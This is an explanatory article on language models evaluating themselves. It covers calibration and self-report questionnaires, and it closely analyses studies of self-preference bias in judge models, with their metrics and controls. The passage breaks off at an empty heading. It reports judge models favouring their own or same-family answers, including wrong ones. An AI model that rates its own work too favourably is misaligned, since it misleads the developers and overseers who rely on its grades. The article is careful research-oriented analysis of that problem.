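# How Far Language Models Can Be Trusted to Evaluate Themselves

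## What does it mean for a language model to evaluate itself?

A language model is a computer program that learns to write by processing very large amounts of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Self-evaluation is any output from a model about the quality of its own work, its chance of being right, or its own abilities and habits. Developers use self-evaluations to compare models and to train new ones, and ordinary users ask for one when they type "are you sure?". People can only tell whether a self-evaluation deserves trust by checking it against an *external criterion*, which is an outside measure such as a test result, a program's output or human ratings.

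None of this requires self-awareness. Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, call the questionnaire answers they collect "simulated" self-assessments, meaning text that a model produces in reply to a prompt, with no implication that it has experiences or a private view of its own workings. The same reading applies to everything below, so "the model gave its answer a 9" means that it printed a 9.

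### Judging, estimating, describing

People often run three different activities together under the heading of self-evaluation.

One form of self-evaluation is judging one's own output. A language model that scores or compares answers is a *judge model*, whether the answers are its own or another model's. Suppose a model writes a short program that sorts a list of dates, then compares it with another model's program and picks the better one. The external criterion is easy to find here, since anyone can run both programs on test cases. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) chose tasks that allow this kind of check: maths problems with a known numerical answer, multiple-choice questions with an answer key, and coding problems with tests. Poems and advice can't be checked this way, so human ratings have to serve as the criterion.

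Another kind of self-evaluation is estimating the chance that one's answer is right. For example, a model might answer "Canberra" when a user asks for the capital of Australia, and put the chance that this is correct at 90%. We can check "Canberra" against an answer key, but checking the 90% takes many questions, because we need to see whether about nine in ten of the answers given that figure are right. The match between stated confidence and actual success is called *calibration*.

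*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) separates two versions of this estimate. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a particular answer being correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability it assigns to answering a question correctly, before any answer has been proposed. Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra component on top of the model to estimate P(IK). The true value for each question is the share of correct answers when the model answers it many times with some randomness. They regard P(True) as a question about the world and P(IK) as a question about the model, though they concede that P(IK) may not be purely about the model, since a model could estimate it well by learning which questions are hard for anyone.

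Estimating P(True) is similar to judging, since in both cases the model reads a finished answer of its own. But when both answers in a comparison are wrong, a judge only has to pick the less bad one, whereas a good estimate of P(True) would be low for both.

In a questionnaire, a model describes itself in general rather than evaluating a particular answer. Jackson and colleagues gave models the General Self-Efficacy Scale, ten statements that psychologists use to measure how capable people feel, such as "I can solve most problems if I invest the necessary effort." The model rates each statement from 1 ("Not at all true") to 4 ("Exactly true"), for a total between 10 and 40, and its success on a set of actual problems can serve as the external criterion. Other questionnaires cover habits. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across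 25 Models*, wrote items about things language models do and people mostly don't, like adding disclaimers nobody asked for. These self-descriptions can be checked by collecting the model's replies to ordinary requests and having people rate them, or by counting the disclaimers.

Success at one of these activities is poor evidence of success at the others. A model might reliably pick the better of two programs but greatly understate its coding ability in a questionnaire. Or it might describe its strengths accurately but always favour its own essays.

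### How a judge model works, and why anyone uses one

Most requests to chatbots have no single right answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) explain why this makes it hard for developers to compare models. Fixed rules for grading open-ended answers are extremely hard to program, and older automatic measures, which score an answer by its similarity to a reference text, do badly. Human ratings work, but they are slow and expensive. A judge model is cheap enough to grade thousands of answers and can output an explanation with each grade. Chen and colleagues list other uses for judge models: supplying the reward signal in training, criticising a draft so that the same model can revise it, and helping people oversee other AI systems.

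A judge can work in three formats. With a *direct score*, it reads one answer and gives it a number, say from 1 to 10. With a *pairwise comparison*, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. With a *rubric*, it checks an answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria, and the score is the number of criteria met. The criteria for a summary of a medical note might be whether it gives the diagnosis, mentions the allergy, and includes only what the note supports.

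Each format has drawbacks. Pairwise comparison quickly becomes expensive because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Six models make 15 pairs per question, and sixty make 1,770. Direct scoring avoids this, but Zheng and colleagues note that it may miss small differences between two answers and that the scores may shift when a developer changes judges. A rubric leaves less room for a general impression, but someone has to write it, and an answer gets no credit for a strength the rubric doesn't list. Developers can also combine formats or give the judge a reference solution to grade against.

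Two biases can affect any judge, whoever wrote the answers. *Position bias* is a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, such as first. *Length bias*, or verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour longer answers even when they are no clearer or more accurate than shorter ones. Researchers usually guard against position bias by running each comparison twice, with the order swapped the second time. Zheng and colleagues then count a win only if the same answer wins both times, while Chen and colleagues also accept one win and one tie. Length bias is harder to deal with, because a model that both writes and favours long answers will appear to favour its own.

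### Where the term self-enhancement comes from

The term "self-enhancement" comes from psychology. Sedikides and Gregg (2008), in *Self-Enhancement*, define it roughly as "taking a tendentiously favorable view of oneself". They credit William James, in his *Principles of Psychology* (1890), with combining centuries of scattered remarks about human vanity into one principle. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues borrowed the term from research on social cognition, the study of how people judge themselves and others, to describe the possibility that a judge model favours its own answers.

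*Self-preference* is a better name than *self-enhancement* for a judge model's tendency to favour its own output more than the output's quality warrants. *Self-enhancement* can then keep its broader meaning of any tendency to assess oneself too favourably, whether in judging outputs, stating confidence or describing oneself.

The concept of self-enhancement does lose something when applied to programs instead of people. Sedikides and Gregg distinguish self-enhancement as an observed effect, an ongoing process, a personality trait and an underlying motive, and the effect can occur without the motive. Someone who finds cycling easy may rate herself an above-average cyclist only because she has forgotten that nearly everyone finds it easy, without any wish to feel superior. For a language model, we need to claim only the observed effect. A model that rates itself too highly shows self-enhancement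 in that sense, but this doesn't establish why it does so.

Whether a self-evaluation is "too favourable" also depends on what it is compared with. According to Zell, Stockus and colleagues (2022), in *Self‐enhancement and physical health*, some researchers ask people to compare themselves with an average peer, while others check self-ratings against external criteria such as expert assessments or objective tests. Kwan, John and colleagues, in *Conceptualizing and Assessing Self-Enhancement Bias*, draw a similar line between comparing self-ratings with a person's ratings *of* others and comparing them with ratings *by* others. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions. If a judge model gives every answer 9 out of 10, including its own, and human raters would give them all a 6, the model shows no favouritism relative to other models but overrates itself by three points relative to the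 human ratings.

A high self-rating may be correct, which is why Zell and colleagues distinguish self-enhancement from self-esteem. Krueger, Heck and Asendorpf (2017), in *Self-enhancement*, also distinguish a general tendency to self-enhance from an actual error about one's own excellence. A judge that always picks its own answer shows the tendency on every question but makes the error only when the other answer was better.

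### Level errors and ranking errors

A self-assessment can go wrong in two ways. A model makes a *level error* when it rates itself too high or too low on average. It makes a *ranking error* when its ratings don't reflect where it performs better and where it performs worse.

To measure ranking errors one needs correlation, a number between −1 and +1 that describes how far two quantities rise and fall together. Among adults, height and weight have a positive correlation: taller people tend to weigh more, with plenty of exceptions. A correlation of +1 means that the paired values lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 that there is no straight-line relation between them, and −1 that one falls steadily as the other rises. For pairs of values x and y with averages x̄ and ȳ, the usual formula is

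r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

To compute the correlation, researchers multiply each x value's distance from the average x by the paired y value's distance from the average y, add up the products, and divide by a quantity that keeps the result between −1 and +1. When x is a self-assessment and y is the external criterion, the result is the *self-criterion correlation*. They can calculate it across tasks for one model or across many models.

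Three invented models, Ash, Birch and Cedar, take a test in four subjects. All three get the same true scores, and each then estimates its own percentage in every subject.

| | True score | Ash's estimate | Birch's estimate | Cedar's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 80 | 95 | 70 | 85 |
| Coding | 70 | 85 | 50 | 65 |
| Medicine | 60 | 75 | 80 | 95 |
| Law | 50 | 65 | 60 | 75 |
| Average | 65 | 80 | 65 | 80 |
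| Correlation with true score | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Ash overrates itself by 15 points in every subject, which is a level error, but it ranks the subjects perfectly. Birch's average self-rating is exactly right, but its ratings don't show which subjects it is better at. Its products in the formula are 75 for translation, −75 for coding, −75 for medicine and 75 for law, which add up to zero. Cedar makes both errors.

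Anyone who knows that Ash's estimates are 15 points too high can subtract 15 from each and get accurate scores in all four subjects. Subtracting the same number from every estimate can't correct Birch's, and a hospital that trusted them would give Birch medical questions because it estimated its score at 80%, when the true figure is 60%. Each statistic also misses the error that the other detects. Ash and Cedar have the same average, and Birch and Cedar have the same correlation, because adding a constant to every estimate doesn't change how far each one is from the average.

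A model can make both errors when judging, too. Suppose tests show that a model's code is better than a rival's on 50 of 100 problems and worse on the rest. If the model judges the code and picks its own exactly 50 times, it makes no level error, but it may have picked its own code on problems where the rival's was better.

Psychologists who study human confidence have long made this distinction. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, use *bias* for the overall level of confidence and *sensitivity* for how well confidence separates a person's right answers from the wrong ones. They warn that a simple correlation between confidence and accuracy can mix the two up. If a person marks every answer "low confidence", her confidence doesn't vary, so it can't correlate with accuracy even if she privately knows which answers are right. The same is true of a model that prints 95%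 after every answer, and no statistic can fix this. For less extreme cases, Fleming and Lau recommend measures such as the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and raising every confidence by the same amount doesn't change the score. Sensitivity also depends on how difficult the questions are. A model that guesses blindly can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because it got the right ones by luck.

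A level error is visible only when the self-assessment and the criterion share a scale, as two percentages do. A questionnaire total, such as 31 out of 40 on a self-efficacy scale, has no natural equivalent in test scores. Jackson and colleagues compare their models' totals with human norms, which average about 29.6 for adults, but a model that scores above that average may simply be more capable than the average adult. Questionnaires can more clearly show a ranking error, in which the models that rate themselves highest are not the ones that perform best.

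### Reliability and validity

An instrument has *reliability* if it gives consistent results. A shoe shop's foot gauge is reliable if it gives the same length every time the same customer steps on it. An instrument has *validity* if it measures what its users take it to measure, so validity depends on the use as well as the instrument. The gauge's reading is valid for finding a customer's shoe size, but it is not valid for judging how fast the customer can run, however consistent it is.

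A questionnaire can be reliable in more than one way. It can give consistent results over time, which Jackson and colleagues tested by giving each model the same scale three times, and also with the statements in shuffled order. Its items can also agree with one another. This agreement is usually measured with Cronbach's alpha, where values near 1 mean that the items rise and fall together. The lengths of a person's left foot, right foot and old shoe will match closely, but they don't show how fast that person can sprint. Similarly, ten matching answers about one's own competence may not measure competence. As Contreras writes, "internal reliability is not evidence of validity". Evidence of validity has to come from outside the questionnaire, usually as a self-criterion correlation.

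Low reliability does limit validity, though, whether it is in the questionnaire or in the human ratings used as the criterion. In the standard theory of test scores, the highest expected correlation between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the questionnaire were perfectly reliable and the human ratings had a reliability of 0.49, even a flawless self-description would correlate with those ratings at only about 0.70. A weak correlation may therefore mean that the model describes itself badly or that the raters disagreed about its behaviour. For this reason, Contreras estimates the reliability of both the questionnaire and the human ratings.

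## How can bias be told apart from a correct judgement that one's own answer is better?

A strong model should often prefer its own answer. Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of maths problems and its rival solves 40%. When only one of them gets a problem right, it is usually the stronger model, so a perfect judge would nearly always pick that model's answer, and the stronger model should do the same if it is the judge. The *self-win rate*, the share of pairwise comparisons in which a judge model picks its own answer, is therefore poor evidence of self-preference. A rate of 85% could come from a fair judge whose answers are excellent or a biased judge whose answers are mediocre.

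Having the rival model judge the same answers doesn't show which model is biased. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answer the same requests and then judge each other's answers against their own. (Qwen models come from Alibaba and Llama models from Meta. 72B and 70B are their sizes in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.) Qwen preferred its own answers in 52.3% of comparisons, Llama preferred Qwen's in 50.0%, and a panel of three other models preferred Qwen's in 54.5%. Measured against the panel, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers and Llama overrated its own. Without the panel, the gap between the two models' verdicts would have looked like mild favouritism by Qwen.

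### Subtracting a gold judgement

A *gold judgement* is a verdict that stands in for the true quality of the answers, like the panel's verdict above. Chen, Wang and colleagues subtract it from the judge's verdict to get the *DBG score*, short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge:

DBG score = share of comparisons the judge awards to itself − share the gold judgement awards to it

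Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's score in the example is 52.3 − 54.5 = −2.2 percentage points. A score above zero indicates self-preference. The panel consisted of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and decided by majority vote. The test items were 500 everyday requests, 500 German sentences to translate into English, and 500 questions that tend to attract false answers.

The subtraction in the DBG score follows from a simple model of judging. Let δ be the true gap in quality between the judge's own answer and the rival's, and let b be the judge's bias towards its own. The judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. A fair judge would pick the same answer with probability σ(δ). The DBG score is the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ), so it is zero when b is zero, however good the judge's answers are.

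The size of a DBG score is harder to interpret. With b = 0.4, a judge whose answer is exactly as good as its rival's picks its own 60% of the time instead of 50%. If its answer is so much better that a fair judge would pick it 95% of the time, the same bias adds less than two percentage points. Two equally biased judges can therefore have very different DBG scores if one judge's answers are closer in quality to its rivals' answers.

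The model also assumes that a judge assesses quality accurately apart from its bias, which small language models don't do. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Instruct models of several sizes with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a DBG score of 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter version had a score of 2.1. They concluded that larger models are less biased. But a judge that chooses at random picks its own answer in half of all comparisons. If its answers deserve to win only 8% of them, its DBG score is 42 points even though it has no bias towards its own answers.

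DBG scores also depend on how good the gold judgements are. On 100 everyday requests, human annotators preferred Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answer to the 8-billion-parameter version's 63% of the time, and the panel did so 66% of the time. The humans and the panel agreed on only 74 of the individual requests, and two judges with those win rates voting independently would agree on about 54. Because the overall win rates are still close, errors by the panel are unlikely to explain a DBG score of 20 or 40 points, but a score of two points is smaller than the three-point gap between the panel and the humans.

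### A net bias can hide errors in both directions

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split the bias of a judge into two parts. They use four quantities:

- *Acc* is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is the better one, according to an answer key or a gold judgement.
- *ILSP*, for illegitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse.
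- *LSP*, for legitimate self-preference, is the average probability that it votes for its own answer when that answer is better.
- *Bias* is the judge's average vote for itself minus Acc, the share it deserves.

The judge's average vote for itself is Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP. Subtracting Acc and rearranging gives

Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

(1 − Acc) × ILSP measures the undeserved credit a judge gives its own answers, and Acc × (1 − LSP) measures the deserved credit it withholds from them. Because the formula subtracts one from the other, a judge can make many errors of both kinds and still have almost no net bias.

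Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 70% of comparisons (Acc = 0.7). The judge picks its own answer in 50% of the comparisons where that answer is worse (ILSP = 0.5) and in 80% of those where it is better (LSP = 0.8). Its unearned credit is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and its unrecognised merit is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so its net bias is 0.01. In 100 comparisons, it picks its own answer about 71 times, when the correct total is 70. But about 15 of those picks are wrong, and it also wrongly picks the rival's answer about 14 times, so about 29 of the 100 verdicts are wrong. In the terms of the previous section, the level error is tiny and the ranking error is large.

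Under this formula, the coin-tossing judge has an ILSP and an LSP of 0.5, so its bias is 0.5 − Acc, which is positive for a model with weak answers and negative for a model with strong ones. If small models judge more or less at random, their DBG scores will be high for that reason alone.

### Counting only the answers that should lose

One way to avoid the cancelling is to look only at comparisons in which the judge's own answer is worse. Chen, Wei and colleagues had eleven judges compare their own answers with those of the same seven rivals, which ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The tasks all had checkable answers: 500 maths problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, and a set of short Python programming problems. The researchers then kept the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

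They calculate two rates from these pairs. The *harmful self-preference propensity* is how often the judge picks its own answer when that answer is wrong and the rival's is right. It covers the same cases as ILSP, but counts final verdicts instead of averaging probabilities. The *legitimate self-preference ratio* is how often the judge is right when it picks its own answer.

| | Maths | Knowledge | Code |
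|---|---|---|---|
| **Picks its own answer when that answer is wrong** | | | |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.7% | 30.1% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.3% | 73.4% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |
| **Is right when it picks its own answer** | | | |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.8% | 33.3% | 53.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.6% | 88.8% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.3% | 84.1% | 85.1% |

Chen, Wei and colleagues conclude that strong models prefer their own answers mostly because those answers are better, but that when a strong model is wrong, it is more likely than a weak one to still prefer its own answer. The pattern is clearest in maths and knowledge tasks and weaker in code.

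Both halves of this conclusion need care. If a strong model's answer is the correct one in 95% of the pairs, it could pick its own answer every time without reading anything and be right 95% of the time. A high legitimate ratio therefore reflects the quality of a model's answers more than its judging. The harmful rate is based on few cases, because strong models make few errors. Qwen2.5-72B's 86.2% in maths is an unweighted average over seven rivals, so each rival counts equally however few problems it won. The rate is 100% against five of them, 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50.0% against Mistral-Small. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with vote probabilities, they got 54.1% for the same model and task, from 20 problems.

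### Separating bias from leniency

A judge that gives scores can be generous to every answer, like the one in the previous section that always gives a 9. If we compared its scores for its own answers with human scores, we would mistake this leniency for self-preference. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem because the judge has to choose one answer over the other.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate leniency from self-preference with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result. Their equation is

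judge's score = α + δ + β × S + γ × own + λ × family + η + ε

S is the score that human raters gave the answer, and β is how strongly the judge's scores follow it. δ is the judge's general leniency or severity (unrelated to the δ in the DBG model). "Own" equals 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γ is the extra score that a judge gives its own answers compared with equally good answers from others. "Family" equals 1 if another model in the judge's family wrote the answer, as when GPT-4o scores GPT-3.5, and λ is the extra score the judge gives those answers. α is a constant, η accounts for differences between the qualities being scored, such as helpfulness and conciseness, and ε is the part of the score that the other terms don't explain.

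For example, suppose β = 0.8, γ = 0.25 and everything else is zero. If humans score the judge's answer and a rival's answer at 0.5 each, the judge gives the rival's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.

To estimate these terms, Spiliopoulou and colleagues had nine models answer 596 prompts and then score all 5,364 answers. Three trained people also rated each answer on six qualities. Even after adjustment for the human ratings, the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high. Two older Claude models showed almost none of this bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low, especially for faithfulness to the source text. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. The effects were small, about 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, but the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o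 was about the same size.

The estimate of γ is only as reliable as the human ratings. Agreement among the raters, corrected for chance, averaged 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. All three gave the same rating 81% of the time, but most answers got high marks, so ratings would often have matched by chance. If GPT-4o's answers really are better than the others and the raters miss this, GPT-4o as a judge might correctly score them higher, and the difference would be counted in γ. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate their results. When they replaced the human scores with scores from judge models outside the family in question, the estimates changed little. That makes rater error a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out preferences that language models share and people don't.

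The regression also leaves out how hard each question is for the judge. A model's own wrong answers are all on questions it failed, while other models' wrong answers include some on questions it could solve. A judge that marks perfectly when it can solve the question and guesses when it can't will therefore overrate many of its own wrong answers and fewer of other models', even though it ignores who wrote them, and γ will be positive. The harmful self-preference propensity has the same weakness, because it counts only questions that the judge got wrong. The worry is realistic, because Chen, Wei and colleagues found that models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations of 0.80 in maths, 0.71 in knowledge and 0.90 in code.

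### Swapping in another model's losing answer

Roytburg and colleagues control for difficulty by keeping the question the same and replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer to a maths problem is 15, the judge answered 12, and a rival answered 15. When the judge compares the two answers, it votes for its own with a probability of, say, 60%. The researchers then have the judge compare the rival's 15 with a third model's wrong answer, perhaps 17. If the judge votes for 17 with a probability of 60% too, it is simply bad at this problem. If the probability drops to 40%, the 20-point difference is the extra preference the judge gives its own answer.

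In symbols, the surplus on question x is

Δs(x) = s(own answer against rival's) − s(substitute against rival's)

where s is the judge's probability of voting for the answer named first, averaged over both orders of presentation. When several models gave losing answers to the same question, they use the average vote for all of them. A paired t-test then checks whether the average surplus is larger than chance would explain.

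They applied this to 37,448 pairs from reproductions of four earlier studies. Two were the studies by Chen, Wei and colleagues and by Chen, Wang and colleagues. The third, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), used news summaries, and the fourth used questions about long reading passages. The judges were mostly models from 2023 and 2024, so the numbers may differ for current models.

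Some of the results, in percentages and percentage points:

| Judge and task | Vote for its own losing answers | Vote for others' losing answers | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, knowledge | 62.0 | 42.7 | 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, code | 25.8 | 15.5 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, knowledge | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, knowledge | 18.7 | 31.3 | −12.6 |
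| Qwen2.5-0.5B, everyday requests | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail news summaries | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 |

On the knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-72B votes for its own losing answers 62.0% of the time, which is 19.3 percentage points more often than it votes for other models' losing answers. Roytburg and colleagues describe this result as a fall from 62.0% to 19.3%, but the first figure is a rate and the second is the difference between two rates.

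Qwen2.5-0.5B's high DBG score of 41.7 points reflects random guessing. On the same kind of requests, against the same rival, it gives losing answers a vote of almost exactly 50%, whoever wrote them.

The control also changes which models look most biased. On code, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest raw rates of voting for its own losing answers among the eleven judges, but the highest surplus over the control. A weak judge can have a high raw rate because it guesses, while a competent judge that rarely votes for other models' faulty programs may still vote for its own more often.

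### How much of the measured bias disappears?

Roytburg and colleagues describe their headline figure, 89.6%, in three ways that can't all be right. According to the paper, the judge's uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference. In the abstract on the International Conference on Machine Learning website, the figure instead refers to the results that remain statistically significant. According to the lay summary on the same page, true self-preference is "absent in 89.6% of reported instances".

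The paper's main results table supports the first wording. It has 54 rows, each for one judge on one task. In each row, we can divide the vote for other models' losing answers by the vote for the judge's own losing answers. For Qwen2.5-72B on knowledge, this gives 42.7/62.0, or 69%. The average is 89.6% over the 50 rows that don't concern news summaries, so a typical judge in the set gives another model's losing answer about nine-tenths as much support as its own. Including the news summaries raises the average to about 93.5%.

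Results like Llama-3.2-3B's raise the average of the ratios. Its reduction counts as 167% on the knowledge questions because it gave other models' losing answers much more support than its own. The reduction is smaller for the large models. For Qwen2.5-72B it is 63% in maths, 69% in knowledge and 60% in code, which leaves more than 30% of the original figure each time.

The other headline figure is that 51% of earlier findings remain statistically significant. In the table, 28 of the 54 rows do, or 52%. Each row is a combination of a judge and a task, not an individual example, and since about half the rows are significant, true self-preference can't be absent from 89.6% of them. With 54 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about three significant results, so 28 is strong evidence that some judges treat their own answers differently. A row that misses the threshold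 doesn't show that a judge is fair. For example, Qwen2.5-7B has a surplus of 9.4 points in maths but just misses the threshold, based on only 29 problems.

The remaining surplus varies by task. In maths, seven of the eleven judges have a negative surplus, and only the two largest Qwen models have a significant positive one. On the knowledge questions, seven of the eleven have a significant surplus, even though these questions, like the maths problems, have an answer key. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that a preference for a certain style of argument, acquired in training, may affect a model's verdicts on the knowledge questions. For translation and truthfulness, the surplus remains significant in all six combinations of judge and task.

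### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

In the pairwise comparisons so far, the judge gives its verdict immediately. Chen, Wei and colleagues also had judges reason step by step before deciding, and the harmful rate fell. On maths, the share of cases in which Qwen2.5-7B picked its own wrong answer fell from 56.9% to 19.3%. The effect was smaller on knowledge questions, where Llama-3.3-70B went from 73.4% to 68.5%. Models trained to reason at length did better. On code, the rate was 50.2% for Qwen2.5-32B without reasoning, 30.1% with it, and 5.4% for a long-reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-32B. This last comparison changes the model and its answers as well as the amount of reasoning.

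A judge that reasons step by step may solve the problem on its second attempt. It would then reject its own wrong answer and anyone else's. This would make its judgements more accurate, which is useful, but no less biased. The swap can separate the gain in accuracy from a reduction in bias. The table gives the surplus in percentage points, first without and then with step-by-step reasoning.

| Judge | Maths | Knowledge | Code |
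|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.7 → −7.3 | 0.3 → −12.2 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.8 → 4.4 | 23.3 → 9.7 | 9.0 → 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 → 18.9 | 10.3 → −4.8 | 6.6 → 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 → 18.4 | 12.9 → 10.3 | 6.9 → 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4 → 8.3 | 17.1 → 10.3 | 0.5 → 2.3 |

The average surplus falls from 6.6 points to 4.4, a small drop compared with the large falls in the harmful rate. On the knowledge questions, the surplus falls for all five judges, although the raw vote for losing answers rises for four of them. Roytburg and colleagues call the findings inconsistent and write that self-preference rises on these questions. In maths, the surplus rises for three judges, including a rise of 21 points for Qwen2.5-14B. The two sets of maths results come from very different numbers of problems (29 and 148 for Qwen2.5-7B), so the individual changes are uncertain.

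### What the swap leaves uncontrolled

The substitute answer has to lose to the same rival on the same question, but it may lose by a different margin. If other models' losing essays are better than the judge's own, a fair judge will give them more votes, and the surplus will be negative or too small.

This may be what happened with the news summaries, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave other models' losing summaries about 18 to 23 points more support than their own. It is unlikely that both models are prejudiced against themselves. The substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from the newer models Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, and those summaries may well have lost by less.

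Right-or-wrong tasks have a different problem, because two wrong answers can differ. In the example above, the judge may work out 12 again while judging. It would then prefer any answer of 12, whichever model wrote it, and vote less often for the substitute's 17. The swap counts this as self-preference, although it comes from repeating a mistake and not from favouring its own work. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by using only substitutes with the same final answer as the judge's. They also tried taking substitutes only from the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy.

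They report that neither change affects their conclusions. That is roughly true for the eleven judges as a group, but the estimates for single models change a lot. Averaged over maths, code and knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B's surplus is 12.8 points with all substitutes, and 7.9 both with substitutes that have the same final answer and with substitutes from the two closest models. Llama-3.3-70B's surplus is 4.4, 13.5 and 2.1 points under the same three rules. When only the two closest models supply substitutes, only Qwen2.5-72B has a positive surplus more than twice its standard error (the typical error from using a limited sample). The evidence that some large models favour their own wrong answers is therefore fairly good, but a ranking of models by their surplus would be unreliable.

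Another of their checks can miss favouritism. They measured how undecided the judges were with *entropy*, which is highest when a vote is split 50–50 and zero when it is certain. Judges were about as undecided over their own losing answers as over the substitutes, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two, and Roytburg and colleagues take this as a sign that uncertainty rather than favouritism drives the votes. But a 70% vote for an answer has the same entropy as a 30% vote. A judge could blatantly favour itself, backing its own losing answers at 70% and other models' at 30%, and this measure would show no difference.

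### When the gold labels come from other models

In maths, code and multiple-choice questions, an answer key or a test determines which answer is worse. For everyday requests, translation, truthfulness and news summaries, Roytburg and colleagues rely on other models to decide, as Chen, Wang and colleagues did. If those models make a mistake, the answer they label as worse may be the better one, and a judge's correct vote for it will be counted as bias.

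Random labelling mistakes do limited damage to the swap because they affect the judge's own answers and the substitutes alike, so they tend to cancel out in the surplus, but mistakes that depend on who wrote the answer don't. The gold labels for the news summaries came from GPT-5.2, which has the same developer as the two judges, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT judges favour other GPT models. If GPT-5.2 does so too, it will label a GPT summary as losing only when the summary is clearly worse, while some of the other models' "losing" summaries will be good ones. A fair judge would then vote more for the substitutes, and the surplus would be negative, as it was. No one has tested this explanation, but the possibility makes the negative values weak evidence about the two judges. A milder version of the problem affects the DBG panel, where Google's Gemini helps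 to grade answers from Google's Gemma models.

A panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. Chance-corrected agreement between pairs of the three panel models was between 0.60 and 0.68. This is much higher than the agreement among the human raters in *Play Favorites*, but the tasks differed, and models can agree because they share preferences. If all three prefer long, tidy answers, the judge may too, and the gold standard then includes a preference that people would regard as a bias.

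Panickssery, Bowman and Feng define self-preference as a judge scoring its own output higher than others' when human annotators consider the outputs equally good. Comparing only answers of equal quality would remove the problem of narrow and wide losses. Roytburg and colleagues recommend that future work use human gold labels, and rubrics instead of a single overall preference. Human labels would remove the risk that the judge and the gold standard share a model's preferences, but each answer would need many raters, because even trained raters disagree. In *Play Favorites*, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.47 on helpfulness and 0.15 on conciseness.

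## How common is self-preference, and do stronger models show less of it?

One of the first studies of self-preference, by Zheng and colleagues in 2023, was inconclusive. It compared the win rates that judge models gave six chatbots with the win rates that people gave them. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, while GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. But the judges also favoured some other models, so the gaps may reflect general differences in how models and people judge answers. Zheng and colleagues wrote that they had too little data, and the differences were too small, to determine whether the models showed self-preference. They added that a controlled experiment is hard to design because rewriting an answer in another model's style can easily change its quality.

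Later reports of the same pattern add only limited evidence. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) found that GPT-4 slightly favoured its own answers, but it used the same judgements that Zheng and colleagues had released. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) covers newer judges that handle images as well as text. In its comparison of three models, judges tended to give their own answers higher average scores, but those answers may have been better.

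### Building pairs of equal quality

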